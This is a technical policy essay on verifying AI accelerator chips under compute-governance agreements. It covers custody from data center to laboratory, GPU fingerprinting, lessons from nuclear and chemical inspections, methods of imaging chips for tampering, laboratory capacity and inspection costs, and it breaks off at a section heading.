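When a chip leaves the data center for a laboratory, inspectors may suspect that the operator has replaced an altered chip with a good one. The operator may worry that inspectors will alter the chip on the way and then report a violation, and its customers may worry that the chip still holds their data. A chain of custody must assure both sides that the laboratory examined the same chip that was running in the rack, that nobody altered it on the way, and that no secrets left the building with it.

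There is no established procedure for doing this with accelerators. The one below borrows from nuclear and chemical inspections.

### From a running chip to a sealed case

Custody should begin while the chip is running, because a chip without power can't give an attestation reply. The reply shows which key was in the tray before anyone touched it. The laboratory can later power up the tray and request a second reply. If both replies are signed with the same key, the laboratory has the same chip, unless someone has copied the key.

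The operator then clears the data from the tray, and a technician pulls the tray out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the host's staff normally take samples at the inspectors' request and in their presence. The same arrangement suits a data center, because inspectors can't easily plant anything in a tray they never handle, and the technician can't easily swap it while they watch.

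Each side puts its own seal on the transport case, because neither can be sure of recognizing a copy of the other's. Before the inspectors leave, they give the host a list of everything they are taking, as the convention requires, and the host countersigns it.

The record below follows one accelerator, which travels with the rest of its GB300 tray. The dates and times are invented.

| Time | Event | Holder | What both sides record |
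|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | Inspectors draw accelerator 3 on tray 12 and seal the front of the tray | Operator | Rack position, seal number |
| 09:05 | The chip answers an attestation request and runs a fingerprint test | Operator | Signed reply, test results |
| 10:00 | The operator clears the tray, shuts it down and locks up the drives | Operator | Number of the drive container |
| 10:30 | A technician breaks the seal and slides out the tray | Operator | Video, tray serial number |
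| 10:45 | Both sides photograph the tray, and inspectors attach a tag | Operator | Two sets of photographs |
| 11:30 | The technician empties the coolant and packs the tray, and each side seals the case | Both sides | Weight, two seal numbers |
| 13:00 | A courier collects the case, with one escort from each side | Courier | Receipt, shock and temperature log |
| Day 3, 16:20 | The laboratory checks in the case and stores it behind two locks, one for each side | Laboratory | Seals intact, weight unchanged |
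| Day 4, 09:00 | Both sides open the case and start the tray in a test rack | Laboratory | Second reply and test results |
| Days 5 to 33 | The laboratory takes images of accelerator 3 and then opens it | Laboratory | Raw images, with a copy for each side |
| Day 40 | The laboratory reports its findings and seals the remains | Laboratory | Report, seal numbers |
| Day 130 | Both sides watch the destruction of the remains | Laboratory | Signed certificate |

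The 90 days between the report and the destruction give either side time to object. If the tray goes back to the data center instead, the return trip needs the same seals and records so the operator can be sure that nobody has added a spying device.

The tag in the record could be a type that the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes for identifying welds. It consists of reflective particles scattered in a clear, brittle adhesive. Inspectors photograph it under light from several angles and compare the pictures later. Peeling off the tag crumbles it, and dissolving the adhesive destroys the pattern of particles. Once the laboratory has removed the cooling plates, it could also tag each accelerator so that nobody can mix up the parts.

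### Recognizing a chip by its physical differences

Someone could steal an attestation key, so a stronger test would use a feature of the silicon that nobody can copy. Chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) describes a way to distinguish graphics processors of the same model by small differences in the speed of their computing units, using only the limited access that a website has to a visitor's machine.

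Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried a related method on data center GPUs. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. Each unit records the value it reads, and together these values show the order in which the units reached the counter, which varies from chip to chip. A starting number, or seed, changes which threads race and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. At about 2.9 seconds per run, recording ten seeds with eight runs each would take about four minutes.

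The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as references and the other two as tests. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match of two test runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

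This result is promising, but it doesn't yet show that the method would work for custody. The laboratory would measure the chip in a different building, after it had lost power, traveled and perhaps changed temperature. Tee and Happel list all of these as conditions they still have to test. Their scoring also picks the closest of the 24 known chips, so it would match even a substitute chip to one of them. A laboratory therefore needs a limit beyond which it rejects the match. Setting that limit may be difficult because runs on the same chip occasionally differed a lot.

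A custody check is easier in one respect, because the laboratory only has to compare a chip with earlier measurements of the same chip, not find it among thousands of others. Researchers could learn much of what is still unknown by measuring a few dozen chips, shipping them to another site and measuring them again. Until they do, a mismatched fingerprint should lead to closer examination, not an accusation. A dead chip can't run the program, so the laboratory has to identify it from tags and photographs.

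### How nuclear and chemical inspectors handle samples

The IAEA's environmental samples are cotton cloths that inspectors wipe over surfaces to pick up dust, which may contain traces of uranium or plutonium. Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski write in *Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards* that each kit arrives with an identification number and normally holds seven cloths, along with gloves, bags for double wrapping and a record sheet. Inspectors work in pairs, with one handling the cloths and the other the equipment. Wagman writes in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* that they first wipe their own clothing to account for any dust they brought with them.

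When a sample reaches the IAEA's laboratory in Austria, staff replace its label with a code that hides its country and place of origin (IAEA, 2016). An analyst who doesn't know whose sample it is can't easily favor or harm that country. Staff then screen the sample, partly by X-raying it through its plastic bag, and at least two laboratories analyze it in more detail. One method dissolves the whole cloth sample and takes three to four weeks on average. The laboratory archives some of the solution in case someone needs to repeat the analysis.

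The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, can usually divide its samples. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* describes splitting each sample into eight portions. The host gets one, which it can test if it doubts the result. Inspectors use two on site, and five are available for outside laboratories. When samples leave the site, at least two laboratories must analyze them.

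The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a test of the whole route in early 2003. Sealed vials of liquid traveled from Singapore to the organization's laboratory in the Netherlands, where staff checked the seals and weights. They then packed a container for each of three outside laboratories. Each container held one real sample and two vials that looked just like it, one a blank with nothing that the laboratories should report and the other containing a chemical that the OPCW had added. All three laboratories found the added chemical and reported nothing in the blank. They also found the same banned or restricted chemical in the real sample, although one laboratory reported a second.

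Transport was less smooth. The container for Britain took about 30 hours, including a night in port because of bad weather. The one for California took almost a week, partly because an airport clearance arrived late. The containers for California and South Africa also spent about 37 hours at a contractor's headquarters. Fiber-optic seals protected the samples in transit, so the OPCW didn't need to give the couriers security clearance. A chip will also go unwatched for hours in transit, which makes the seals on its case very important.

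A 2025 case shows how custody can be challenged. Ukraine asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to examine two grenades, parts of a drone, and soil and plants its investigators had collected near the front line. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), the visiting team checked the original seals, then packed and sealed each item again. Staff at the OPCW's laboratory opened the samples in front of Ukrainian observers, and two outside laboratories found the riot-control agent CS.

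The team had not seen the samples collected, so it had to reconstruct their earlier custody from videos, file data, documents and interviews. It concluded that the chain was intact. TASS, a Russian state news agency, still stressed that only Ukraine had collected the samples. Chip inspectors can prevent this objection by having both sides watch the chip's removal.

### A chip can't be split eight ways

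The OPCW could divide the extracts from the grenades between two laboratories, but it could cut open each grenade casing only once. A chip presents the same problem. Cutting it into quarters doesn't produce four equivalent samples, because a malicious change may occupy a tiny spot on just one of them. Once a laboratory has stripped away a layer of circuits, a second laboratory can't repeat the examination if the operator disputes the finding.

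The other accelerators on the tray have already left the rack, so they can be held under seal as a reserve without any further removal. If the laboratory reports an alteration in accelerator 3, a second laboratory can open accelerator 4. Finding the same change there would strongly confirm the report, and is likely if the cheater altered whole trays or the change came from the factory. Finding no change would neither confirm nor refute the report, since someone may have altered only one chip.

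X-rays and other imaging methods that don't damage the chip give both sides a record of its condition on arrival. That record could expose a component that someone in the laboratory added later, but it can't confirm a change too small to appear in the images.

Specialists from both sides can also examine the chip together at the same bench. They agree on each step before anyone removes a layer, keep identical copies of the raw images, and stop to record anything unexpected before continuing. This comes closest to a repeatable test because each side sees the evidence while it still exists. It also lets both sides see the designer's circuits and each other's methods. A side that expects a bad result could stall by refusing to agree to the next step, so the laboratory should be free to continue with its original plan after, say, 48 hours.

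The laboratory can keep the remaining fragments, including the package, the memory stacks and whatever is left of the processor, under both sides' seals. These may help settle whether the laboratory examined the right chip, but they can't show what a missing layer looked like.

A good plan would take the images first, examine the sampled chip jointly, and keep its neighbors sealed until both sides accept the report. The joint examination matters most because it is the only one of the three safeguards that helps when a single chip has a change too small to appear in the images.

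Like the OPCW, an inspectorate could also test laboratories with look-alike samples. It would add one altered and one unaltered chip to each batch. Scrapped accelerators of the same model would be a cheap source of these chips. Someone would have to cover the serial numbers on all the chips, because a coded label on the bag can't hide a chip's identity if its serial number is visible.

### Ownership and compensation

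An inspection agreement should specify who owns the chip at each stage and who may keep the pieces. The owner will want a working replacement, and the chip's designer will want to keep the pieces away from competitors. The simplest solution is for the inspectorate to provide a replacement tray when it takes the old one, and to take ownership of the old tray at the same time.

Compensation for a returned tray can be based on rental prices. At $10.85 an hour for each B300, a tray of four accelerators earns about $1,040 a day. An operator with no spare loses about $42,000 in rent if the tray is away for 40 days. This figure somewhat overstates the loss because the operator saves on electricity.

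A chip that the laboratory destroys is harder to price, because its rental income doesn't show what another one would cost. Suppliers usually sell these accelerators as part of trays or racks under negotiated contracts, so there may be no clear price for a single one. A fixed payment would also go out of date quickly if prices changed as fast as rents did in 2026. Providing a replacement of the same model avoids both problems if the manufacturer can deliver one promptly.

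The inspectorate should pay for a chip before it knows the inspection result. If it owed compensation only for unaltered chips, it would save money by reporting tampering, and the operator would have a reason to distrust the report. The inspectorate could reclaim the payment if the final finding was that the owner had altered the chip. An owner who unknowingly bought a chip altered at the factory should keep the money.

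### Crossing borders

Sending a chip to a laboratory can require an export license. Avellar and Grunewald use "export" to include re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Shipping a tray from Malaysia to a laboratory in a third country could therefore need US approval. The shipment would also need a control classification, an invoice, an air waybill and a statement of its intended use.

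Nobody can collect all of this within a day or two of drawing a random sample, so the original export license should authorize later shipments to named laboratories. A treaty could do the same for every member country.

Customs inspection is a separate risk, because an officer who opens the case breaks both seals. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes samples carried by inspectors inviolable and exempt from customs duties, including in member countries the inspectors pass through. An AI treaty would need a similar rule. The OPCW also learned from its exercise that each stopover adds another country's regulations, so a direct flight is worth paying for.

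These difficulties are a good reason to do as much of the analysis as possible near the data center. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls for on-site analysis where possible. Inspectors could use a mobile X-ray machine to examine most sampled trays without taking them across a border, and only those chosen for destructive examination would have to travel.

The choice of laboratory depends on who is inspecting. For a US export-control case, a laboratory in the United States is practical because the chips are already subject to US law and the designer is nearby. A foreign operator may not trust that laboratory, so the operator should be able to send an observer. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a finding made only by the other's nationals.

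The IAEA avoids depending on one country by using many laboratories. Its *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* reports 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries, including Russia and the United States. The equivalent for a single chip would be a joint examination in a third country. This seems the fairest arrangement for a treaty, but few neutral countries are likely to have the equipment for the most advanced chips. Any laboratory chosen should also have to pass regular tests. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* lists chain of custody as well as analysis among the skills its laboratories must demonstrate in testing.

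### A broken seal or a missing hour

The IAEA calls an unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". After the war of June 2025, inspectors had no access to the nuclear material at affected sites in Iran for five months. In a confidential report described in PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the agency wrote that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the material and that its verification was long overdue. After such a gap, inspectors can't carry on as before because they don't know what happened to the material in the meantime, although the gap isn't proof of cheating.

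A gap in a chip's custody should likewise go into the record at once. If the escorts lose sight of the case for an hour at an airport and find it with both seals intact, the laboratory can continue, with a note in the report. If either seal is broken, nobody should open the case until both sides have photographed it.

The laboratory must then work out what someone could have done in that time. Swapping a tray or changing its firmware might take minutes, and reworking a circuit board perhaps an hour. Changing the circuits inside a finished chip would take far longer and need specialized equipment. If the attestation reply, tags and photographs all match the data center's records, the laboratory can still examine the silicon with some confidence. It should treat its findings on the firmware and board as doubtful.

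How much a test result proves also depends on who held the chip during the gap in custody. If the operator held it, a clean result proves little, because the operator could have swapped or restored the chip. Evidence of tampering would still count, since the operator had no reason to incriminate itself. If the inspectors held it, a clean result still supports the operator, but a finding of tampering proves little because the inspectors could have altered the chip themselves.

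An operator that knows an altered chip is in the sample might break its seal to spoil the evidence. Replacing that chip with another drawn at random wouldn't deter this, because the new one would probably be clean. The inspectors should instead examine the other accelerators from the same tray, and then other trays from the same rack, where a cheater is more likely to have altered several chips. They should also keep the original chip listed as unexplained, even if all its neighbors are clean.

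## Examining a chip in the laboratory

Once the laboratory has confirmed that it has the right chip, it should start with the tests that leave the chip intact. Either side can repeat these tests, and the results may show technicians where to look when they later take the chip apart. The table lists the main methods and gives rough estimates of how long each would take for one accelerator. A micrometer is a thousandth of a millimeter, and a nanometer is a thousandth of a micrometer.

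| Method | What it can reveal | Smallest visible detail | Time | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical inspection | Added or swapped parts, reworked solder, false markings | About 1 micrometer | Hours | Yes |
| X-ray imaging | Parts and wiring hidden in the board or package | About half a micrometer | Hours to days | Yes |
| Electrical tests | Changes in timing, resistance or power use | No image | Hours | Yes |
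| Infrared imaging | Large blocks of circuitry | About half a micrometer | Hours | Usually |
| X-ray ptychography | Transistors and wires in a tiny region | 4 to 19 nanometers | Hours to days per region | Not if the region is cut out |
| Electron microscopy | Transistors and wires across a whole layer | A few nanometers | Weeks to months | No |

### Tests that leave the chip working

Technicians first photograph the board and packages under a microscope and compare the images with pictures of an unaltered tray. According to Harrison and colleagues, researchers have written software that reads part numbers, counts and measures pins, and checks the texture of a part's surface. This could expose a replaced or relabeled component.

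An X-ray machine can then scan the tray from many angles and build a three-dimensional image, much like a hospital CT scan. This reveals hidden components but not modern transistors. The semiconductor industry has no great option for quick in-house imaging of details below 500 nanometers without damaging the chip, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, imaged part of a chip without cutting it out, but they first had to add a layer of platinum to the chip. It also came from an old 130-nanometer manufacturing process. (The industry labels its processes in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips.)

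Acoustic imaging sends ultrasound through the package and records the echoes. It can reveal gaps where someone has separated two layers and glued them back together.

On a test bench, the laboratory can measure how the board delays and reflects signals and what electromagnetic radiation the running chip gives off. An added component may change these values, but so may temperature and ordinary manufacturing differences, so the laboratory needs measurements from several unaltered trays for comparison. Electrical tests cost less than electron microscopy, but they can miss a malicious circuit. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a circuit can stay inactive until it receives a rare trigger, which normal testing may never supply.

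### Looking through the back of the chip

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can look through the back of a bare chip at the circuits on its front. The equipment is small enough for an inspection team to carry. In principle, inspectors could check every chip this way without destroying any, but Dorschel and colleagues note that the resolution is limited. Infrared light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of about a micrometer or more, and an ordinary microscope can't separate details much smaller than half the wavelength. An infrared picture might therefore show that the chip is the wrong design or has an extra block of circuitry, but it couldn't show a single altered transistor.

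Before taking infrared images of an accelerator's chip, someone would have to remove the cooling plate and any lid over the silicon. The imaging would therefore be an addition to a full on-site examination, which already takes over five hours per tray. Inspectors could use it to decide which of the opened chips to send to a laboratory. Researchers have also proposed adding optical markers to chips so that different circuit elements look different in infrared light, but this wouldn't help with accelerators already in service.

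### Opening the package and removing layers

*SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering and analyzing the circuits of finished hardware. It describes dissolving plastic packages in acid and milling away the metal lid of a package that holds several chips. A laboratory that opens only an accelerator's processor leaves the memory stacks unexamined.

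Technicians often start by cutting straight through one chip to learn the thickness and material of each layer. In an inspection, they should cut a chip from a scrapped accelerator of the same model and save the sampled chip. They then remove the sampled chip's layers one at a time by polishing, chemical etching or bombarding the surface with ions. They have to keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the next layer. An electron microscope photographs each exposed layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles, identifies the wires and transistors, and lines up the layers to reconstruct the circuit.

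To examine only the transistors, the laboratory can instead thin the silicon from the back until they become visible. It has to thin the silicon very evenly because electron microscope images are sensitive to the thickness of the remaining material, according to *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023). This method exposes the standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that designers combine into larger ones. It is faster than removing every layer, but it leaves most of the wiring unchecked.

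The equipment for this work costs millions of dollars. Karadağ and colleagues also describe a widening gap between academic research and current manufacturing processes. Of the 30 sets of tools or data that researchers had published with their papers, Karadağ's team could reproduce the main results for only seven.

### Forty changes in four chips

In the most relevant public test, from 2023, Puschner and colleagues in Germany worked with four chips, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes, and their design files. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so the chips' designer, Thorben Moos, changed the design files instead. The rest of the team then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were. They took several thousand images of the chips' lowest layers and used software to compare each standard cell with the design file.

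Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip. The software also flagged about 500 untouched cells, out of more than 1.5 million. Dust was one difficulty because a single speck on the smallest chip can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips.

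In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a new method. It compares each cell's pattern of tiny vertical connections with the average pattern from up to 50 cells of the same type. The table covers only the six changes on each chip in which one standard cell replaced another.

| Process | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
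| 90 nanometers | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nanometers | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nanometers | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nanometers | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The original method missed half of the replaced cells on the smallest chip. The new one found them all, but it reduced false alarms on only two of the four chips. On the 65-nanometer chip, it misidentified bright flaws in the images as connections. Examining the 28-nanometer chip took about 23 hours of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of an analyst's time.

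This kind of imaging may miss some changes even with perfect pictures. Dorschel and colleagues conclude that this is partly because of how manufacturers design their cells, and they expect the problem to get worse below 28 nanometers. Chip designers can reduce the problem by avoiding the cells that are hardest to check. In a 28-nanometer test design, this increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. For existing accelerators, a clean result means only that the laboratory found no visible change.

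Today's accelerators are made with much newer processes than 28 nanometers, and nobody appears to have published a similar blind test on one. They also have far more cells. At the 2023 false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms, and checking each for one minute would take an analyst nearly three years of full-time work. The laboratory could use software to compare the flagged spots with the same spots on a second chip, because dust and scratches are unlikely to appear in the same places on both.

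### X-ray images of single transistors

Ptychography can show details this small without removing the chip's layers. An X-ray beam moves across the sample in small, overlapping steps, a detector records how the sample scatters the beam at each step, and a computer reconstructs the image. Combining scans from many angles produces a three-dimensional image.

A team in Switzerland used this method to image part of a commercial chip at a record resolution of 4 nanometers, according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. The previous record, from 2017, was 15 nanometers. The sample was less than 5 micrometers across, and the team had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. Collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that a planned upgrade of the X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one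 hour.

Other groups have imaged larger areas. In *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022) scanned a cube 20 micrometers wide in less than three hours. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that a block 100 micrometers wide and 5 micrometers deep would normally take more than two months to image. They used machine learning to cut the time for a smaller block from 68 hours to 38 minutes.

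The table shows these results scaled up to an accelerator, assuming a processor area of 8 square centimeters and one instrument running without a break.

| Result | Area imaged, in square micrometers | Time | Time for the whole processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 4-nanometer image | 20 | 40 hours | 186,000 years |
| The same with the upgraded source, in theory | 20 | 1 hour | 4,600 years |
| Block 100 micrometers wide | 10,000 | More than 2 months | More than 13,000 years |
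| Cube 20 micrometers wide | 400 | Less than 3 hours | Less than 700 years |
| Smaller block with machine learning | 418 | 38 minutes | 140 years |

The fastest method may also be the least suitable for finding tampering. Kang and colleagues take far fewer measurements and use a neural network, trained on other parts of the same chip, to fill in the rest. If someone has altered a circuit, the network might fill in the usual pattern instead of the altered one.

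Members of the Swiss team acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. The methods are more promising for checking a few suspicious spots. The Paul Scherrer Institute has built another instrument that images flat samples without cutting out a piece, and it reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometers on a chip made with a 16-nanometer process. If a laboratory found a change while taking one accelerator apart, it could use such an instrument to examine the same spot on the neighboring accelerators before removing any of their layers.

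### Choosing a reference

The laboratory can compare its images with a reference chip or with the designer's layout file. Comparison with a reference chip from the same batch can reveal a change made to a single chip after manufacture, but not one caused by an altered mask, which the reference chip would share. Comparison with the layout file can reveal a change the factory made to the mask, but only if the file is genuine. A designer that had added a malicious circuit could supply a file that includes it.

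The inspectorate could require designers to deposit a hash of each layout file when production starts. This would prevent a designer from preparing a special file after a dispute begins, although the original file could still contain a malicious circuit. Designers also revise their chips, so the laboratory would need the file for the exact version it was examining.

A laboratory can partly check an accelerator without any reference by comparing the chip's many copies of the same processing unit with one another. This would reveal a change in one copy, but not a change in all of them or in a circuit that appears only once.

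The inspectorate could also use the layout file to measure the laboratory's recognition rate. As in the 2023 study, it would make small changes to a copy of the file and count how many the laboratory found. This would cost much less than manufacturing altered chips.

### Protecting the designer's circuits

A full set of images is nearly a copy of the chip's design. Lee, Wilson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* that a leak could let competitors copy a chip or lead to many counterfeits. Photographing one layer of an 8-square-centimeter processor at one pixel every 10 nanometers produces 8 trillion pixels. At one byte per pixel, the images take up 8 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. If both sides receive copies of the raw images, those copies should therefore stay in sealed storage at the laboratory.

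Lee and colleagues propose a way to share image-analysis software without sharing the designer's images. They started with 505 small images of a smart card chip and generated 5,000 artificial ones with different layouts. Software trained only on the artificial images traced the circuits in real images better than software trained on 350 real ones. A designer could do this training itself and give outside laboratories only the finished software. This protects the training images but not the sampled chip, because the laboratory still has to photograph the chip's circuits.

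Limiting who sees the photographs would help more. A computer with no network connection could compare them with the layout file and list only the mismatches. Analysts would then see small sections of the photographs around those spots, with an observer from the chip's designer in the room. The inspectors could use the altered layout files described above to test whether the computer omits mismatches from its list.

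The laboratory may not need the whole layout. The 2026 method checks whether a cell looks like others of its type, so the designer could provide a map of cell positions with coded labels and leave out the wiring. The map would still reveal something about the design, but much less than the whole layout would.

### How many chips a laboratory could examine

No published figure exists for the number of accelerators a laboratory can take apart in a year, so an estimate has to start with how fast a microscope can scan a chip. If a microscope records one pixel every 10 nanometers and spends one microsecond on each, scanning one layer of an 8-square-centimeter processor takes about 93 days. A laboratory with four microscopes, each scanning 70% of the time, has about 1,020 microscope-days of scanning a year.

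| Examination | Microscope-days per chip | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| Optical, X-ray and electrical tests only | 0 | About 250 per test bench |
| One twentieth of the transistor layer | 5 | About 180 |
| The whole transistor layer | 93 | About 11 |
| Fifteen whole layers | 1,390 | Fewer than 1 |

The first row is based on one chip per working day. In the second, staffing is the limit, and four teams each prepare and analyze one chip a week for 45 weeks.

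The estimate of 11 accelerators a year is probably optimistic. Lee and colleagues spent 10 microseconds on each pixel, and at that speed the same laboratory would finish about one a year. Newer circuits may also need pixels of 5 nanometers, which would quadruple the time. Microscopes designed for chips might recover some of that time. Planners could reasonably assume that one laboratory can examine the whole transistor layer of three to ten accelerators a year. The 22 deep examinations planned for a site with 100,000 accelerators would then take one laboratory two to seven years.

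Examining a twentieth of the layer is much faster, but the laboratory has to choose which twentieth. The circuits that store keys, check firmware and enforce limits on use are the obvious candidates. A cheater who knew this would alter a different part, so the laboratory should also examine some areas at random.

Prices are even less certain. If the laboratory cost $10 million a year to run and examined ten whole transistor layers a year, each would cost $1 million, about ten times the annual rental income from a B300 at the rate used earlier. Examining a twentieth of the layer would cost about $56,000 per chip.

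Existing laboratories might not add much capacity for examining chips. The laboratories that test chips for export to China under the US rule of January 2026 check performance specifications, which they can do without opening the chip. Chip factories run failure-analysis laboratories that may have suitable microscopes, but a factory suspected of altering chips can't examine them itself.

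## How many inspections operators could tolerate

A site with 100,000 accelerators can supply 876 million GPU-hours a year, so its operator could tolerate hundreds of tray removals if each one stopped only a few machines. But inspections also require technicians, escorts, spare trays and laboratory time, and some of these run out long before the computing time does.

### A year's budget for a large site

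Suppose the site has 25,000 GB300 trays in about 1,400 racks and runs one synchronous training job all year. Inspectors choose 230 accelerators at random, which gives them a 90% chance of finding an altered one if 1% are altered, and technicians pull the trays that hold the chosen accelerators. If each removal separately stops the whole job for 10 minutes, the site loses 3.8 million GPU-hours, or 0.44% of the year's total. If technicians instead pull each tray during a restart that would have happened anyway, and the tray's rack of 72 accelerators stays idle for four hours, the site loses about 66,000 GPU-hours, or 0.008%.

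Inspectors may want to repeat the sample during the year. Baker's full formula multiplies the sample size by the number of repetitions per year, so monthly samples of 230 chips require 2,760 removals a year. That is somewhat more than the 2,302 removals required for a single annual sample that looks for a violation involving 0.1% of the chips.

| | 230 trays a year | 2,302 trays a year | 230 trays every month |
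|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time lost, one stop per tray | 0.44% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Computing time lost, during existing restarts | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| Operator's staff hours, circuit boards only | 840 | 8,400 | 10,100 |
| Operator's staff hours, cooling plates removed | 3,700 | 37,000 | 44,000 |
| Trays damaged | 2 | 23 | 28 |
| Trays away at any time, if all go to a laboratory | 25 | 250 | 300 |
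| Share of accelerators destroyed, if a laboratory opens each sampled chip | 0.23% | 2.3% | 2.8% |

Each board examination takes an escort and one technician 1 hour and 50 minutes. Removing the cooling plates takes an escort and two technicians 5 hours and 20 minutes. Laboratory trips last 40 days, as in the custody example. The 1% damage rate is a guess because nobody has published one.

Inspecting the larger sample would take up less computing time if technicians group the work. The 2,302 accelerators would be spread across only about 1,120 racks, with an average of two trays in each. Technicians can swap two trays one after the other in under three hours, so a single four-hour stop is enough for both. That cuts the computing time lost during existing restarts from 0.08% to about 0.04%. If inspectors have to stop the job themselves, removing ten trays per stop would cut the loss from 4.4%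 of the year's computing time to 0.44%.

Inspectors could also spread 230 removals over the year, at about 19 a month. The site would lose no more computing time than in a single round, and a cheater who kept altered chips in place all year would still face a 90% chance of discovery. For a violation that lasted only three months, the chance would be about 44%. Removing 230 every month would give a 90% chance of discovery each month, but the site would lose 12 times as much computing time.

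### Staff and spare trays run out first

Restarts that would happen anyway would provide plenty of opportunities to remove trays. If the site's servers failed as often as those in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, the training job would restart about 10,500 times a year. If one tray were removed at each restart, even the monthly rounds would need only about a quarter of those restarts.

There might not be enough inspectors, though. A team of ten, the most that New START allowed, could work as five pairs. In an eight-hour day, the team could examine the boards of about 22 trays, so a sample of 230 would take ten or eleven working days. With the cooling plates removed, it could examine only seven or eight trays a day, and the sample would take 31 working days. The team couldn't complete that inspection every month, even though monthly inspections would use only 0.09% of the site's computing time.

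Examining 230 boards every month would take the operator's staff 10,100 hours a year, or the work of five or six full-time employees. A company with billions of dollars of hardware can afford that. Finding enough qualified inspectors may be harder, especially if one inspectorate has to cover dozens of sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that physical inspections are possible now but are labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

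The site's 500 or so spare trays limit how many trays inspectors can send away. If 3% of the accelerators fail each year, on 3,000 different trays, and each repair takes 40 days, repairs alone keep an average of about 330 trays away. Sending one yearly sample of 230 to a laboratory would raise the average to about 355. Monthly samples would raise it to about 630, leaving roughly 130 slots empty.

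Damage would probably be a smaller problem, unless the 1% guess is much too low. At a damage rate of 5%, monthly rounds would put 138 trays with 552 accelerators out of service each year, compared with the 3,000 that fail anyway. The operator would still object, because it would know that the inspectors had caused the damage.

Destructive examination reaches its limit much sooner than any of these. Opening 230 accelerators removes only 0.23% of the site's stock, or 0.92% if the other three on each tray can't return to service. But if one laboratory can examine the whole transistor layer of three to ten accelerators a year, examining 230 in a year would take between 23 and 77 laboratories.

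### What operators already put up with

Salpekar and colleagues at Meta write that ordinary synchronous training "works fine" on 32,000 GPUs, where failures waste about 3% to 5% of GPU time, but they call the 44% effective training time they estimated for 100,000 GPUs "unacceptable". Inspecting a yearly sample of 230 would add a loss well below what they consider fine, even with a separate stop for every tray. Monthly rounds with separate stops would add a loss of 5.3%, which is more than all the failures in the 32,000-GPU job.

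However, operators tolerate failures because they have no choice, and Meta worked hard to reduce the losses they cause. It might not accept an equal loss from inspections, which a government could choose to stop.

Maintenance is a fairer comparison because operators choose to do it. At the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 650 maintenance interruptions a year. Inspecting a sample of 230, with a separate stop for each, would add about a third as many interruptions, and repeating this every month would add more than four times as many. If the monthly inspections took place during existing restarts, the site would lose as much computing time as it would by switching off every rack for eight hours once a year.

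Cloud contracts set tighter limits on individual machines. Providers commonly promise that a server will be available for 99.5% or 99.9% of each month. A promise of 99.9% allows about 44 minutes of downtime, so an 80-minute tray swap would break it. A promise of 99.5% allows about 3 hours and 40 minutes, which is enough for the swap but not for a four-hour rack stop.

A provider that breaks an uptime promise usually owes the customer a credit on their bill. If the credit were 10% of the monthly bill, a customer renting four B300s at $10.85 an hour each would get back about $3,200. Many contracts also exclude maintenance that the provider announces in advance. An operator can avoid breaking the promise by moving the customer's work to a spare server before the inspection, so these promises limit how inspectors remove trays more than how many they remove.

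Nuclear plants, which are already inspected, offer a comparison. Baker reports that checking the full inventory of a large plant can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days and tends to involve a shutdown. Baker assumed that an average nuclear facility loses two days of production a year to IAEA inspections. If that assumption is right, the loss is 0.55% of the year, slightly more than a 100,000-GPU site would lose to 230 separate stops.

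### Comparing inspections with the price of the hardware

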